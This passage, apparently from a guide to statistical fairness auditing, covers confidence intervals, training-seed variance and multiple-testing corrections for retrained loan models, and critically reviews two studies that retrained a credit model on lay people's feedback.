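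Pairing can narrow or widen the interval. In simulations by Ceross and Zhu, correlation between the two models' decisions roughly halved the variance of the estimated change when the same group was behind under both models. When the update reversed which group was behind, the correlation raised the variance by about half, because the errors in the two gaps added up. The analyst should still use the paired table in that case, because an interval that ignored the correlation would be too narrow.

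The formula works for acceptance, true-positive and false-positive rates, where both models' rates have the same denominator. It doesn't work for PPD, because each model accepts a different set of people, or for DPR and the Theil index, which aren't differences between rates. For these metrics, the analyst can use the *bootstrap*. A computer draws 1,000 people at random from the held-out set, allowing repeats, and keeps each person's two decisions together. It recalculates the metric for both models, records the difference and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of these differences approximates the sampling error. For Consistency, the analyst should keep the original neighbour lists in every resample, because someone drawn twice could otherwise become their own nearest neighbour.

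### Applying a decision margin

An interval that excludes zero shows that the gap probably changed, but the change may be too small to matter. The lender therefore needs a *decision margin*, the smallest change that counts as an improvement or a harm, and has to set it before seeing the results. Ceross and Zhu compare the interval with the margin ε as follows:

- the gap fell if the whole interval lies below −ε;
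- the gap rose if the whole interval lies above +ε;
- any change was within the margin if the whole interval lies between −ε and +ε;
- the audit is inconclusive in all other cases.

With a margin of 0.01, the running example shows a reduction because the upper end of the interval, −0.015, is below −0.01. With a margin of 0.02, the result is inconclusive. A lender that chose the margin after seeing the results could therefore pick the one that gave the conclusion it wanted.

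If the rates stayed the same, about 30% more repayers in each group would narrow the interval enough to show a reduction at the 0.02 margin. Showing that a gap has *not* changed takes far more data. Even if the estimated change were zero, an interval of this width would run from −0.045 to +0.045. To fit it within ±0.01, the lender would need about twenty times as many repayers, or roughly 8,000 in group A and 4,000 in group B. Most lenders' audits of small groups will therefore be inconclusive, and a finding of "no significant change" is not good evidence that the gap stayed the same.

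Pass-or-fail verdicts can also be unreliable when a result is close to the threshold. Zhang and Chu examined 60 audit verdicts for a language model and two kinds of small prediction model. In 17 cases the sampling interval contained the threshold. Switching to a lower-precision setup reversed 6 of those verdicts and none of the other 43. A lender whose interval contains the threshold should report the interval and treat the verdict as provisional.

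### Why small gaps look bigger than they are

EOD measures the size of a gap but ignores which group is ahead, so it makes small gaps look larger than they are. Suppose repayers in both groups have the same chance of a loan. In one audit, group A may come out 2 points ahead by chance, and in the next, group B may come out 2 points ahead. The signed gaps, +2 and −2, average zero, but the absolute gaps average 2. The exaggeration is greatest when the true gap is small compared with the sampling error.

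Ceross and Zhu show that the error need not cancel when the analyst subtracts one model's gap from the other's. In their example, the frozen model has a rate of 50% in both groups, and the updated model has 50% in one and 55% in the other, so updating widens the true gap by 5 percentage points. The table gives the average result for three audit sizes, counting only people with the relevant outcome, such as repayers.

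| People in the two groups | Frozen gap overstated by | Updated gap overstated by | Average estimate of the 5-point increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 and 100 | 8.93 | 4.79 | 0.86 |
| 100 and 400 | 4.46 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 1.99 | 0.04 | 3.05 |

Even the largest audit misses almost two fifths of the harm on average. Averaging ten reporting periods of this size cuts the random variation to about a third, but the estimates then cluster more tightly around 3.05 points instead of the true 5. In 2,000 simulated ten-period audits, a common type of bootstrap interval contained the true change only 12% of the time. The same intervals were reliable about the direction of the change, though not its size. With a margin of half a percentage point, they correctly showed an increase in 58% of audits and never gave a wrong conclusion.

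The bias understates both the harm of an update that opens a new gap and the benefit of one that closes an old gap. The lender's update is the second kind. If its true gaps were 0.10 before retraining and 0.04 after, audits of this size would measure about 0.100 and 0.045 on average, so they would understate the improvement by half a percentage point.

The interval of −0.105 to −0.015 refers to the signed gap, group A's rate minus group B's, which doesn't have this bias. But signed changes can mislead when the groups switch order. A gap that goes from +0.10 to −0.10 has a signed change of −0.20, although the disparity is the same size. The updated gap of 0.04 is only about one standard error from zero, so the lender can't be sure that group A is still ahead. The lender should publish both models' signed gaps along with the change.

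### More conclusions, more mistakes

Ceross and Zhu also tested how often different intervals lead an auditor to the right conclusion. They simulated populations that changed over ten reporting periods and, in the setting they studied most closely, retrained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on a fixed schedule. Because they had designed the populations, they could calculate the true change in each gap. They audited each of twenty such retraining histories 100 times, with 1,250 fresh records per period and a margin of half a percentage point.

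They compared two ways of turning bootstrap results into an interval. A *percentile interval* runs from L to U, the limits of the middle 95% of the results. A *basic interval* reflects that interval around the original estimate D, so it runs from 2D − U to 2D − L. Both use the same resamples and have the same width, so they differ only in position. The table gives the results for the true-positive gap.

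| 2,000 audits | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic interval led to nearly five times as many correct conclusions, but the share of conclusions that were wrong rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. Thirteen of the 43 wrong conclusions were that a reduction had occurred when it had not, which is the mistake most likely to stop a lender from looking further.

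In one of these audits, the true gap had grown by 2.1 percentage points, but the estimate from the sample was a fall of 1.9. The percentile interval, from −3.2 to +1.6, was inconclusive, while the basic interval, from −5.4 to −0.6, indicated a reduction. The upper end of the basic interval was so close to the margin of −0.5 that even five million resamples were not enough to determine which side it was on.

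Ceross and Zhu also tried a more cautious interval, with guaranteed coverage of at least 95% under their sampling assumptions. It would have prevented such errors, but with 1,250 records per period it was inconclusive in every audit of a model that had changed. The percentile interval improved with more data, giving the correct conclusion in 4% of audits at the smallest sample size and 57% with 20,000 records per period.

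Neither percentile nor basic intervals were better in every case. Across 64 artificial configurations, the basic interval had lower coverage in 41 and higher coverage in 19. In the example where the frozen model had no gap, basic intervals contained the true change 69% of the time, against 12% for percentile intervals. The counts of 78 and 376 come from one selected setting, with one type of model and simulated people, and either method could do better on another lender's data. A lender can run the same kind of test by simulating a known change with its own group sizes and counting how often its method gets the answer right.

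Ceross and Zhu also kept each updating history fixed while repeating the audits. Their error rates therefore account for the chance of drawing an unusual sample of applicants, but not the chance that another training run would have produced a different model.

### One model or the whole procedure

To claim that the updated model has a smaller gap than the frozen model, the lender only has to account for sampling error, because both models already exist. To claim that retraining on feedback reduces the gap, the lender also has to measure how much the gap varies from one training run to the next, because the same procedure might have produced a different model.

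Suppose the developers repeat the feedback retraining with different random seeds, and the true-positive gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs. The variance from training is then 0.02² = 0.0004. Adding the sampling variance of 0.00054 gives a total of 0.00094, so the standard error is 0.031 and the interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.00. The lender can still say that this updated model has a smaller gap, but the evidence that the retraining procedure reduces the gap is now borderline.

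More training runs would narrow the interval. If the lender retrained five times and the average change was still −0.060, the variance from training would fall to 0.0004/5 = 0.00008. With the same sampling variance, the interval would run from about −0.109 to −0.011. Further runs would narrow it only slightly, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of applicants.

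Testing on more applicants doesn't reduce the variation between runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, a study of speech recognition, increased its accent test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The sampling interval for its measure of disparity became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22.

To attribute a change to the feedback, the lender also has to compare the updated models with models from control retraining, which vary between runs too. If it has one run of each and the gap varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both, the difference between the two gaps has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2 = 0.028. The gaps would have to differ by more than 1.96 times that amount, or about 0.055, for the seed to be an unlikely explanation. The speech study, which uses the same rule, describes its own estimates from six runs as accurate only to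 an order of magnitude, so a lender with three or four runs shouldn't rely heavily on its estimate of the standard deviation.

### How much training randomness matters

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the source of this variation. They trained small neural networks to predict from US census records who earned more than $50,000. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data many times, reshuffling it each time. They trained 50 networks with the same shuffles but different starting weights, and 50 with the same starting weights but different shuffles.

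The shuffling caused nearly all the variation in AOD. When two runs shared their shuffles, their AOD rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they shared only their starting weights, the correlation was 0.04. Overall performance varied much less than fairness, so a developer who checked only performance could easily have thought the runs were equivalent.

This instability was greatest for small groups. High-income women were the rarest combination of group and outcome in the data, and their predictions changed during training almost twice as often as those for any other combination. A lender should therefore expect the most variation between runs in the groups for which it also has the fewest test records.

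Ganesh and colleagues also found that the data a model had seen most recently strongly affected its fairness. They could shift accuracy from one group to another by rearranging the records for a single extra pass, with little effect on overall performance. In feedback retraining, if developers feed in the stakeholders' cases last, part of the change may come from the order of the data rather than the judgements. A control with the same order would help to separate the two effects.

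For lenders that can't train a network many times, Ganesh and colleagues suggest saving it after each pass through the training data and measuring how its fairness varies within a single run. In their tests, this variation closely matched the variation across 200 separate runs. The method depends on the network still changing after its accuracy has levelled off, so it won't work for a fully trained logistic regression, which reaches the same solution whatever the seed.

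Newer studies also find large differences between runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, error rates for Black speakers differed by 4.68 percentage points across the six runs, while the sampling interval for one run was 1.76 points wide. On speech similar to the training data, the same runs differed by just 0.04 points, so routine testing on such speech would not have exposed the problem. Training on about twice as much data, with more variety, weakened the effect of the random seed but didn't remove it.

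*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) accounts for both kinds of error. The study compared models that decide which articles of law apply to a document. For each of seven articles and five seeds, it calculated a paired bootstrap interval for the change in the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions. In one comparison by ethnicity, the intervals indicated a change for four articles with one seed, but for only one or two with each of the other seeds. No article showed a change consistently across the seeds. A team that had trained with only the seed that showed four changes could have published findings that the other runs did not support.

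### Decisions that depend on the run

Even without a random seed, a model's predictions depend on which past applicants happened to be in its training data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 logistic regressions on different resamples of the COMPAS records on criminal defendants. All 100 models agreed on one defendant but split evenly on another.

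They measure this with *self-consistency*, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If B models produce B₁ acceptances and B₀ rejections,

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

An applicant whom 7 of 10 models accept has a self-consistency of 1 − 42/90 = 0.53, close to the 0.5 of a coin toss. With random forests, a more flexible type of model, about half the people in the COMPAS test data scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored about 0.5. Yet the average gaps in error rates between racial groups were fairly small. A lender could therefore report stable group metrics while many of its individual decisions depended on chance.

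The 14 repayers in the paired table who lost their loans may have lost them because of the feedback, or because they were borderline applicants whose decisions any retraining might have flipped. If the lender has several control runs, it can check how often those runs reject each of the 14. When most control runs accept an applicant and most feedback runs reject them, the feedback is the more likely cause.

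Cooper and colleagues go further and argue that many published disparities come from studying only a few models. They combined many models into one and let it abstain when the models disagreed too much. The unfairness that others had reported in standard datasets, including one on German credit, then largely disappeared. But they measured fairness only on the people for whom the combined model made a decision. In one income dataset, the error rate was almost 40% for the people it set aside. A lender would still have to decide about such applicants, and a disparity could return then.

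Variation between runs also gives a lender the chance to choose a fairer model. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that a model picked at random from a set with nearly the same accuracy is usually much less fair than the fairest one in the set. The sets they studied include every possible list of decisions, even those that no real training method would produce, so they probably overstate what a lender could achieve. Still, a lender that has trained ten versions has good reason to prefer the fairest.

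A team that uses the held-out set to choose the fairest of ten retrained versions needs new data to measure how fair that version is. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.02, the smallest of ten is about 0.03 below the average by chance. A small gap found this way is also weak evidence that the feedback helped, since picking the best of ten control runs could have produced a similar improvement.

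### Many metrics at once

If a lender uses a 95% interval to test one metric for change and nothing has changed, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Taka and colleagues' battery produces 17 scores. If the 17 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%. If a report highlights the one metric that improved, that improvement could easily be due to chance.

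The tests are not independent, because all 17 scores come from the same people and overlap in what they measure. For example, AOD averages two gaps, and one of them, the gap in true-positive rates, is EOD. If all 17 scores moved together perfectly, the chance of any false alarm would fall to 5%, but a false alarm on one metric would be a false alarm on all of them. For overlapping metrics, the chance usually lies between 5% and 58%, although unusual patterns of dependence can push it as high as 85%. The average number of false alarms per audit is 17 × 0.05 = 0.85 in every case. Because the metrics overlap, the lender may have only one piece of evidence when several related metrics improve together.

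Corrections for multiple testing usually start from *p-values*. A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one in the sample if nothing had changed in the population. In the running example, the fall in EOD is 2.59 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.0096.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, m. Holm's correction also keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it detects more real changes. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its limit and treats that result and all later ones as unproven. Holm's method works however the tests are correlated.

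Suppose the lender tests five metrics and gets the p-values in the table. The value 0.0096 is for EOD, and the others are invented. The last column gives the limits for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls a different kind of error.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0020 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.0096 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.0200 |
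| 0.0150 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0300 |
| 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.0400 |
| 0.4000 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, four metrics would count as changed. Of these four, two still count under Bonferroni's method and three under Holm's. If the lender had tested all 17 scores, Holm's first limit would have been 0.0029, and EOD would have passed only if at least twelve other metrics had passed before it. Whether a lender may claim an improvement can therefore depend on the number of metrics tested, which is a good reason to name a few primary metrics in advance.

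Holm's method gives a yes or no for each metric, but a lender with a decision margin needs intervals. *Simultaneous intervals* are wide enough that all of them contain their true values in 95% of audits. With Bonferroni's method and five metrics, each interval extends 2.58 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. The interval for EOD then runs from −0.1197 to −0.0003, which excludes zero but no longer shows a reduction larger than the 0.01 margin. With 17 metrics, it runs from about −0.129 to +0.009.

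The bootstrap can give narrower simultaneous intervals than Bonferroni's method because it accounts for the overlap between metrics. In each resample, the computer calculates how many standard errors each metric has moved from its original estimate and records only the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 as the standard-error multiplier for every interval. If the metrics mostly move together, it will be well below the 2.97 that Bonferroni's method requires for 17 metrics.

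*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses this idea to audit a model across many overlapping groups, such as every combination of race, sex and age. The method adjusts the bounds for group size, because uncertainty about the smallest groups would otherwise make all the bounds too wide to be useful. Its guarantee holds for large samples. In one of the paper's simulations, bounds meant to all be correct at once 90% of the time were so 84% of the time with 100 records and 88% with 1,600.

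Cherian and Candès distinguish *certifying* a group, which means showing that the model treats it acceptably, from *flagging* it as possibly harmed. They limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, because it may leave people exposed to harm. They allow a few false flags, which lead only to unnecessary investigation, and limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are wrong.

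The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by comparing the kth smallest of m p-values with k/m times the chosen rate. It finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. In the table, it accepts four changes at a rate of 5%. Cherian and Candès applied it at 10% to the COMPAS data to look for groups whose false-positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, a pattern that comparisons by race alone would have missed.

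The procedure isn't valid under every kind of correlation. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves its version valid for groups that don't overlap. Cherian and Candès also cover overlapping groups when each person's result is yes or no. Their proof for overlapping groups doesn't directly apply to a before-and-after comparison, because a person's decision can improve, worsen or stay the same. However, they expect the method to work more widely than they have proved.

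A lender can use both standards in the same audit. It should require simultaneous intervals or Holm's correction before announcing that an update made its model fairer. To decide which groups to investigate for possible harm, it can control the false discovery rate and accept that some flags will be wrong.

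## What happened when loan models were retrained on lay people's feedback

Taka and colleagues ran two experiments in which lay people objected to a loan model's decisions and the researchers retrained the model on the objections. They published the first study in 2023 and added the second in a 2024 revision. In the first, retraining on all participants' objections narrowed most of the measured gaps between groups. In the second, participants could watch two fairness metrics while they worked, but the model retrained on all their feedback had wider error-rate gaps for gender and age than the original model.

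### The first study

The applications came from Home Credit, a consumer lender whose data was used in a 2018 prediction competition. The researchers trained an XGBoost model on 70,000 records and kept 30,000 for testing. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it.

Fifty-eight participants marked the model's decisions on other applications as fair or unfair. They could also say that an attribute, such as income or gender, should count for more or less. The researchers did all the retraining after the sessions, and they concede in the 2023 version of the paper that participants were arguably "flying blind", since nobody saw what their feedback did to the model.

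The researchers turned this feedback into training data in three ways:

- **All labels.** A case that someone called fair keeps the model's decision as its label, and a case that someone called unfair gets the opposite label.
- **Only "unfair" labels.** The researchers add the cases that people objected to, with the decision reversed, and leave out the rest.
- **Labels and weights.** The researchers use all the labels and also the changes people made to the importance of attributes.

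Suppose ten people look at the same rejection and two call it unfair. Retraining on all labels adds eight copies of the case marked "reject" and two marked "accept" to the training data, so the model mostly learns to keep rejecting similar applicants. Retraining on only the "unfair" labels adds just the two "accept" copies, so the eight people who didn't object have no influence.

Using all the labels can teach the model to repeat its mistakes, though leaving some out sounds undemocratic. When a participant calls a decision fair, the model's own output becomes a training label. If the model wrongly rejected someone who would repay, and a participant calls the rejection fair, the retrained model learns the same mistake again.

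The researchers also varied whose feedback they used. They built a *global* model by pooling everyone's feedback and retraining once. They built each *personalised* model by adding one participant's feedback a case at a time and retraining after each case. A lender that wants one policy for all its applicants would deploy something like the global model. The personalised models are more useful for finding out whether different people's feedback changes the model in different ways.

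### Results of pooling everyone's feedback

| Method | Accuracy | Consistency | Theil index | Main changes in group metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | Worse | Better | Worse | DPR better for gender and age, worse for marital status |
| Only "unfair" labels | Worse | Worse | Worse | DPR, EOD and AOD better for all three attributes; PPD worse for all three |
| Labels and weights | Worse | Worse | Worse | PPD much better for gender and marital status |

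Taka and colleagues considered the method that used only "unfair" labels the most promising because it alone improved the same metrics for gender, marital status and age. Nine of its seventeen fairness scores improved (DPR, EOD and AOD for each of the three attributes), and at least five got worse. The nine overlap because AOD includes EOD.

PPD moved the other way, as we would expect from Chouldechova's identity when base rates differ. A lender could reasonably accept that trade-off, but a report that covered only DPR and AOD would not show it.

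This method also had the largest fall in accuracy, from 66.59% to 64.95%, or about 490 more decisions that disagree with the recorded outcome on 30,000 test records. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance in which applicants were tested. Even if the two accuracies had come from separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4 percentage points, a quarter of the fall. Some loss was predictable because accuracy is measured against the recorded outcomes, which the feedback does not depend on.

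A simpler possible explanation for part of the improvement in DPR is that the retrained model accepts more people overall. If participants objected mainly to rejections, retraining on their feedback would have this effect. Because DPR is a ratio, it can rise when acceptance rates go up by the same amount in every group. None of the seventeen scores measures the overall acceptance rate, so ruling this out would require comparing the models at the same acceptance rate.

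### A change of 404 per cent

The changes in CDD for age were small in absolute terms. They look like the most dramatic effects in the study when given as percentages (−199%, +161% and +404% under the three methods) because the initial value was 0.0004.

A rise of 404% from 0.0004 brings CDD to about 0.002. The oldest or youngest applicants' share of rejections would then exceed their share of acceptances by about a fifth of a percentage point, a gap few people would notice or care about. An AOD that rises from 0.10 to 0.11 increases by only 10%, but the absolute increase is about six times as large.

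The change of −199% is odder still, because it takes CDD from about 0.0004 to about −0.0004. That is an improvement if the ideal is zero or less, but practically no change if the ideal is exactly zero. Either way, CDD has barely moved, and a percentage computed from such a small baseline mostly reflects the baseline. Absolute changes avoid this problem.

Using percentages also affects comparisons between metrics. In the second study, Taka and colleagues noted that AOD changed the most, as in the first, and took this as support for using AOD to evaluate fairness. But AOD is ideally 0 and DPR is ideally 1, so the same absolute change is usually a much larger percentage of AOD. In one of the second study's results for age, DPR fell by 0.15 (23%) and AOD rose by 0.08 (24%). A metric that changes a lot also doesn't necessarily measure what matters most.

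### One person's feedback

In the 2023 version of the paper, retraining on all participants' pooled "unfair" labels improved DPR and AOD for gender, marital status and age. When the researchers retrained on one participant's labels at a time, both metrics improved for gender in most cases, but worsened for marital status and age in the great majority.

A cluster analysis grouped the participants by these effects. Feedback from the largest cluster greatly improved DPR and AOD for gender, and feedback from a few of its members also improved them for marital status or age. In the second-largest cluster, every participant's feedback made both metrics worse for age. Feedback from a small third cluster slightly improved fairness for gender and age but reduced it for marital status.

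Taka and colleagues suggested that pooling might draw on the "wisdom of the crowd", the idea that many people's combined judgement is better than most of their individual judgements. That is possible, but the researchers also summarised the two sets of results differently.

The result for a global model describes one model, trained on all the feedback. The result for a participant is a *running average* over all the models that the researchers trained as they added that person's feedback. Here is an invented participant who objects to six decisions:

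| Objections included | DPR of this model | Running average |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.730 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.764 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.777 |

If the initial model had a DPR of 0.80, the running average of 0.777 suggests that this person made the model about 3% worse. But the model retrained on all six objections has a DPR of 0.84, which is 5% better. No model in the table has a DPR of 0.777, and a lender could not deploy one that did.

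If the six values had come in the opposite order, the average would still be 0.777, but the final model would have a DPR of 0.76. The running average doesn't show whether a person's feedback gradually helps or does harm.

Averaging is useful because DPR in the table jumps from one objection to the next, and the last value may be favourable by chance. A running average smooths these jumps and describes the typical model during the session. But it gives the model retrained on a single objection as much weight as the model retrained on all of them, so it tends to understate the full effect of a person's feedback. Comparing individuals with the crowd would require the final personalised models, preferably with each trained several times to account for the jumps.

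### The second study

In the second study, 66 people recruited through the online platform Prolific could see the effects of their feedback. The interface displayed DPR and AOD for gender, age and marital status, and graphs of the model's acceptance rate for each group. Participants could add other attributes. They could mark a decision as unfair, but no longer as fair, and adjust the weights of attributes with sliders. After each objection, the program retrained the model and updated its predictions and the metrics. Participants who disliked the effect could undo their last piece of feedback.

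Before they started, participants chose a statement about fairness in loan decisions. Thirty-one of the 66 picked "People should be treated the same whether they are protected by law or not". Twenty-five picked a statement against disproportionate disadvantage to legally protected groups, and nine picked one about treating similar people the same way.

Taka and colleagues interpreted the most popular answer as support for counterfactual fairness, so they added a flip test for gender, marital status and age. That interpretation is debatable, because someone who thinks legal protection is irrelevant might object just as strongly to a model that favours car owners, and the test doesn't cover that. The researchers calculated the flip test afterwards, so the participants never saw it.

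The table gives the results for the global models. For the flip test, the score is 1 if no decision changes.

| Score | Initial model | Only "unfair" labels | Change | "Unfair" labels and weights | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | −1.0% | 68.0% | −2.7% |
| Consistency | 0.67 | 0.66 | −0.6% | 0.66 | −0.8% |
| DPR, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | −2.0% | 0.78 | −7.9% |
| DPR, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | +4.7% | 0.69 | −2.8% |
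| DPR, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | −7.5% | 0.53 | −22.9% |
| AOD, gender | 0.14 | 0.16 | +16.8% | 0.20 | +45.9% |
| AOD, marital status | 0.24 | 0.23 | −4.5% | 0.24 | −2.0% |
| AOD, age | 0.34 | 0.39 | +13.3% | 0.42 | +23.8% |
| Flip test, gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.9% | 0.88 | −0.2% |
| Flip test, marital status | 0.92 | 0.93 | +0.8% | 0.94 | +1.8% |
| Flip test, age | 0.85 | 0.84 | −1.2% | 0.85 | +0.2% |

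Retraining with labels alone improved four of the ten fairness scores and worsened six. Retraining with both labels and weights improved three and worsened seven. The largest losses were for age. With weights, the age group with the lowest acceptance rate got loans at barely half the rate of the group with the highest, down from about two thirds before retraining.

The researchers had chosen to display DPR and AOD because both had improved in the first study, so the second study is a useful test of that finding. The improvements mostly did not recur. Across three attributes and two methods, only three of the twelve DPR and AOD results were improvements, all for marital status.

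We also can't tell whether PPD rose again in the second study, because its tables leave out PPD, along with EOD, CDD and the Theil index.

### Checking the conclusions against the table

Taka and colleagues describe the losses for gender as so slight that the results still count as fair, and say that DPR for gender remains above 0.8. This is true of the model retrained on labels alone, but DPR is 0.78 in the model retrained with weights. AOD for gender also rose by almost half, from 0.14 to 0.20, which is hard to call slight.

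The paper reports that participants seemed to focus on marital status, with an average improvement of 2.77% across both methods. The table has six percentage changes for marital status, and 2.77% is the average of the five that are improvements. Including the sixth, a 2.84% fall in DPR under the method with weights, lowers the average to 1.84%. Neither average is very informative, because both mix three metrics with different scales.

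Their conclusion that feedback can improve fairness metrics, "especially AOD and CF for protected attributes" (CF is the flip test), also needs qualifying. In the global models of the second study, AOD improved only for marital status. Flip-test scores improved in four cases out of six, by less than 2% each time, though these percentages make the gains look smaller than they are. For marital status, the score rose from 0.92 to 0.94, so the share of decisions that depend on marital status fell from about 8% to about 6%, a cut of roughly a quarter on the rounded figures.

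The personalised models support the conclusion somewhat better. On average across participants, AOD for age improved by 5.1% with labels and by 6.8% with weights, and the flip test for age improved by about 2%. But DPR for age got worse by 6.9% with labels and 5.6% with weights, and AOD for gender got worse by 6.1% and 5.2% respectively. Results also varied widely between participants. Most improved AOD for age considerably, but some made it much worse.

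In the first study, individual participants' feedback mostly harmed fairness on age, but pooling the feedback improved it. In the second, individual feedback improved AOD for age on average, while the pooled feedback worsened it. Participants in the second study saw DPR and AOD only for a model retrained on their own feedback, not for the pooled model, so they had no chance to undo objections that did harm when combined with everyone else's.

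Pooling the feedback was harder because the researchers showed everyone the applications in the same order. Many people therefore judged the same cases, and the pooled data contain repeated and possibly conflicting versions of them. Taka and colleagues report that feedback had much stronger effects in personalised models and suggest that this repetition explains the difference. On average, though, the effects were weaker in the personalised models. AOD for gender rose by 5% to 6% in those models and by 17% and 46% in the global ones. Some participants' feedback had large effects, but in both directions, so these partly cancel in the average.

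### Feedback, retraining or chance

The results tables in both studies give one value for each metric and method, without confidence intervals, repeated runs with other random seeds or a control retraining. The large test set in the first study keeps sampling error small for broad groups such as men and women, but some age bands and marital statuses can be small groups, and these may largely determine DPR.

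Repeating the runs with new seeds might not have added much, because XGBoost can train without random choices, and then a new seed has no effect. Adding relabelled cases will usually change some of the trees, regardless of who chose them or why, so the control with random label flips would be more useful. If DPR and AOD improved less under that control, or got worse, the first study would be much stronger evidence for lay feedback than it is now.

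The contrast between the two studies is also weak evidence about the effect of showing people the metrics, because the studies had different participants, interfaces and training sets. The second study's initial model already had a DPR of 0.85 for gender, so it had less room to improve on that measure. To isolate the effect of the display, the researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the metrics or not, and keep everything else the same.

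The possible overlap between the second study's 100 displayed applications and its test set probably matters less. If that test set was as large as the first study's, the 100 applications would make up about 0.33% of it, so wrong decisions on all of them could lower accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 0.7 and 1.9 points. The overlap could matter more in a small age band, where a few decisions can change the highest or lowest rate.

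The working conditions probably didn't help. Participants had 20 minutes to give feedback and rated the task as mentally demanding. In their written responses, they described the interface as complex or confusing 21 times and complained of too much information or too little time 17 times, though they also praised the interface as easy and clear 11 times. Taka and colleagues recommend allowing at least an hour.

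### What participants paid attention to

Both studies recorded which attributes people reweighted. The table gives the share of participants who changed each attribute's weight at least once.

| Attribute | First study (58 people) | Second study (66 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Car ownership | 59% | 42% |
| Years in employment | 40% | 50% |
| Gender | 40% | 39% |
| Type of income | 38% | 42% |
| Income | 31% | 59% |
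| Occupation | 31% | 38% |
| Marital status | 29% | 35% |
| Age | 29% | 67% |

In the first study, more people adjusted car ownership than any other attribute. On average, they wanted it to count for less and years in employment to count for more. The sizes of these changes are hard to interpret because the researchers again used percentages and some weights had started at zero, which made the average change for income infinite. Fewer than half the participants adjusted any given protected attribute. The 2023 version of the paper therefore calls the improvements in group metrics "happy accidents" that occurred while people were trying to fix something else.

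That seems a fair reading of the first study, and it should worry a lender hoping to repeat the result. If people improve DPR by accident, a different group reviewing other applications may just as easily make it worse, as mostly happened in the second study.

Taka and colleagues repeat in their revised paper that fewer than half of the participants interacted with the protected attributes. In the second study, this is true of gender and marital status but not of age, which 44 of the 66 participants reweighted. Age was also the attribute they used most often to filter the list of applications. These counts make it unlikely that the fairness scores for age fell because participants didn't consider age in their feedback, a possibility Taka and colleagues raised. More plausibly, participants did consider age but disagreed about how much it should count. The average change in its weight was only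 −1.5%, as we would expect if some raised it and others lowered it by similar amounts.

The interface may have drawn participants' attention to age, because it showed the model's fairness for age by default and age had the worst scores of the three attributes. But it also showed gender, and the share of people who reweighted gender hardly changed between the studies.

When asked how they had checked fairness, participants most often mentioned the graphs of acceptance by group (39 responses). They mentioned DPR in 36 responses and AOD in 29, but in 35 they described looking through applications and judging by intuition. Someone who judges single cases by intuition may never notice that the gap for age is growing.

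Income, employment and property affect whether a person can afford the loan. Taka and colleagues suggest that many participants were judging affordability. If so, no metric in the battery measures what they were trying to improve. Participants in a later credit-rating study, *I think this is fair* (2025), also raised affordability, and said that a model should not use certain features at all. The study's prototype dealt only with outcomes, so it could not test either idea. In another credit-rating study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), some of the 18 participants wanted a rule that one feature should never be more important to the model than another. A lender could check such a rule before and after retraining, but only by inspecting how the model uses its inputs, since decisions and repayments alone would not show whether the model followed it.

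### Feedback that makes the metrics worse

Some participants' feedback widened the measured gaps. Taka and colleagues call this "poor" feedback and discuss leaving it out, either by dropping particular objections or by ignoring people who consistently give such feedback. They also warn that someone could use the system to deliberately make a model less fair.

They recognise that what counts as "poor" feedback under any such filter depends on the metric. In the personalised models of the second study, average AOD for age improved while average DPR for age got worse. A developer would therefore classify the people who produced that pattern as helpful when screening feedback by AOD, but as harmful when screening by DPR.

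Filtering the feedback also undermines the reason for asking people. Suppose a lender collects objections from 60 people, keeps the 30 whose feedback raises DPR and retrains the model on those. DPR will probably rise, but the lender has in effect chosen DPR as its definition of fairness, and it could have adjusted the model for DPR directly without asking anyone. It also couldn't truthfully present the result as what the 60 people wanted.

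Sabotage is a more serious reason to filter feedback, but a change in a fairness metric is a poor way to detect it. Someone who sincerely thinks that young applicants with short work histories should not get large loans will widen the gap between age groups, and so will someone who dislikes young people. A lender would learn more by asking people for their reasons than by comparing two values of AOD. If the lender uses metrics to screen feedback, it has to compute them on records other than the final test set.

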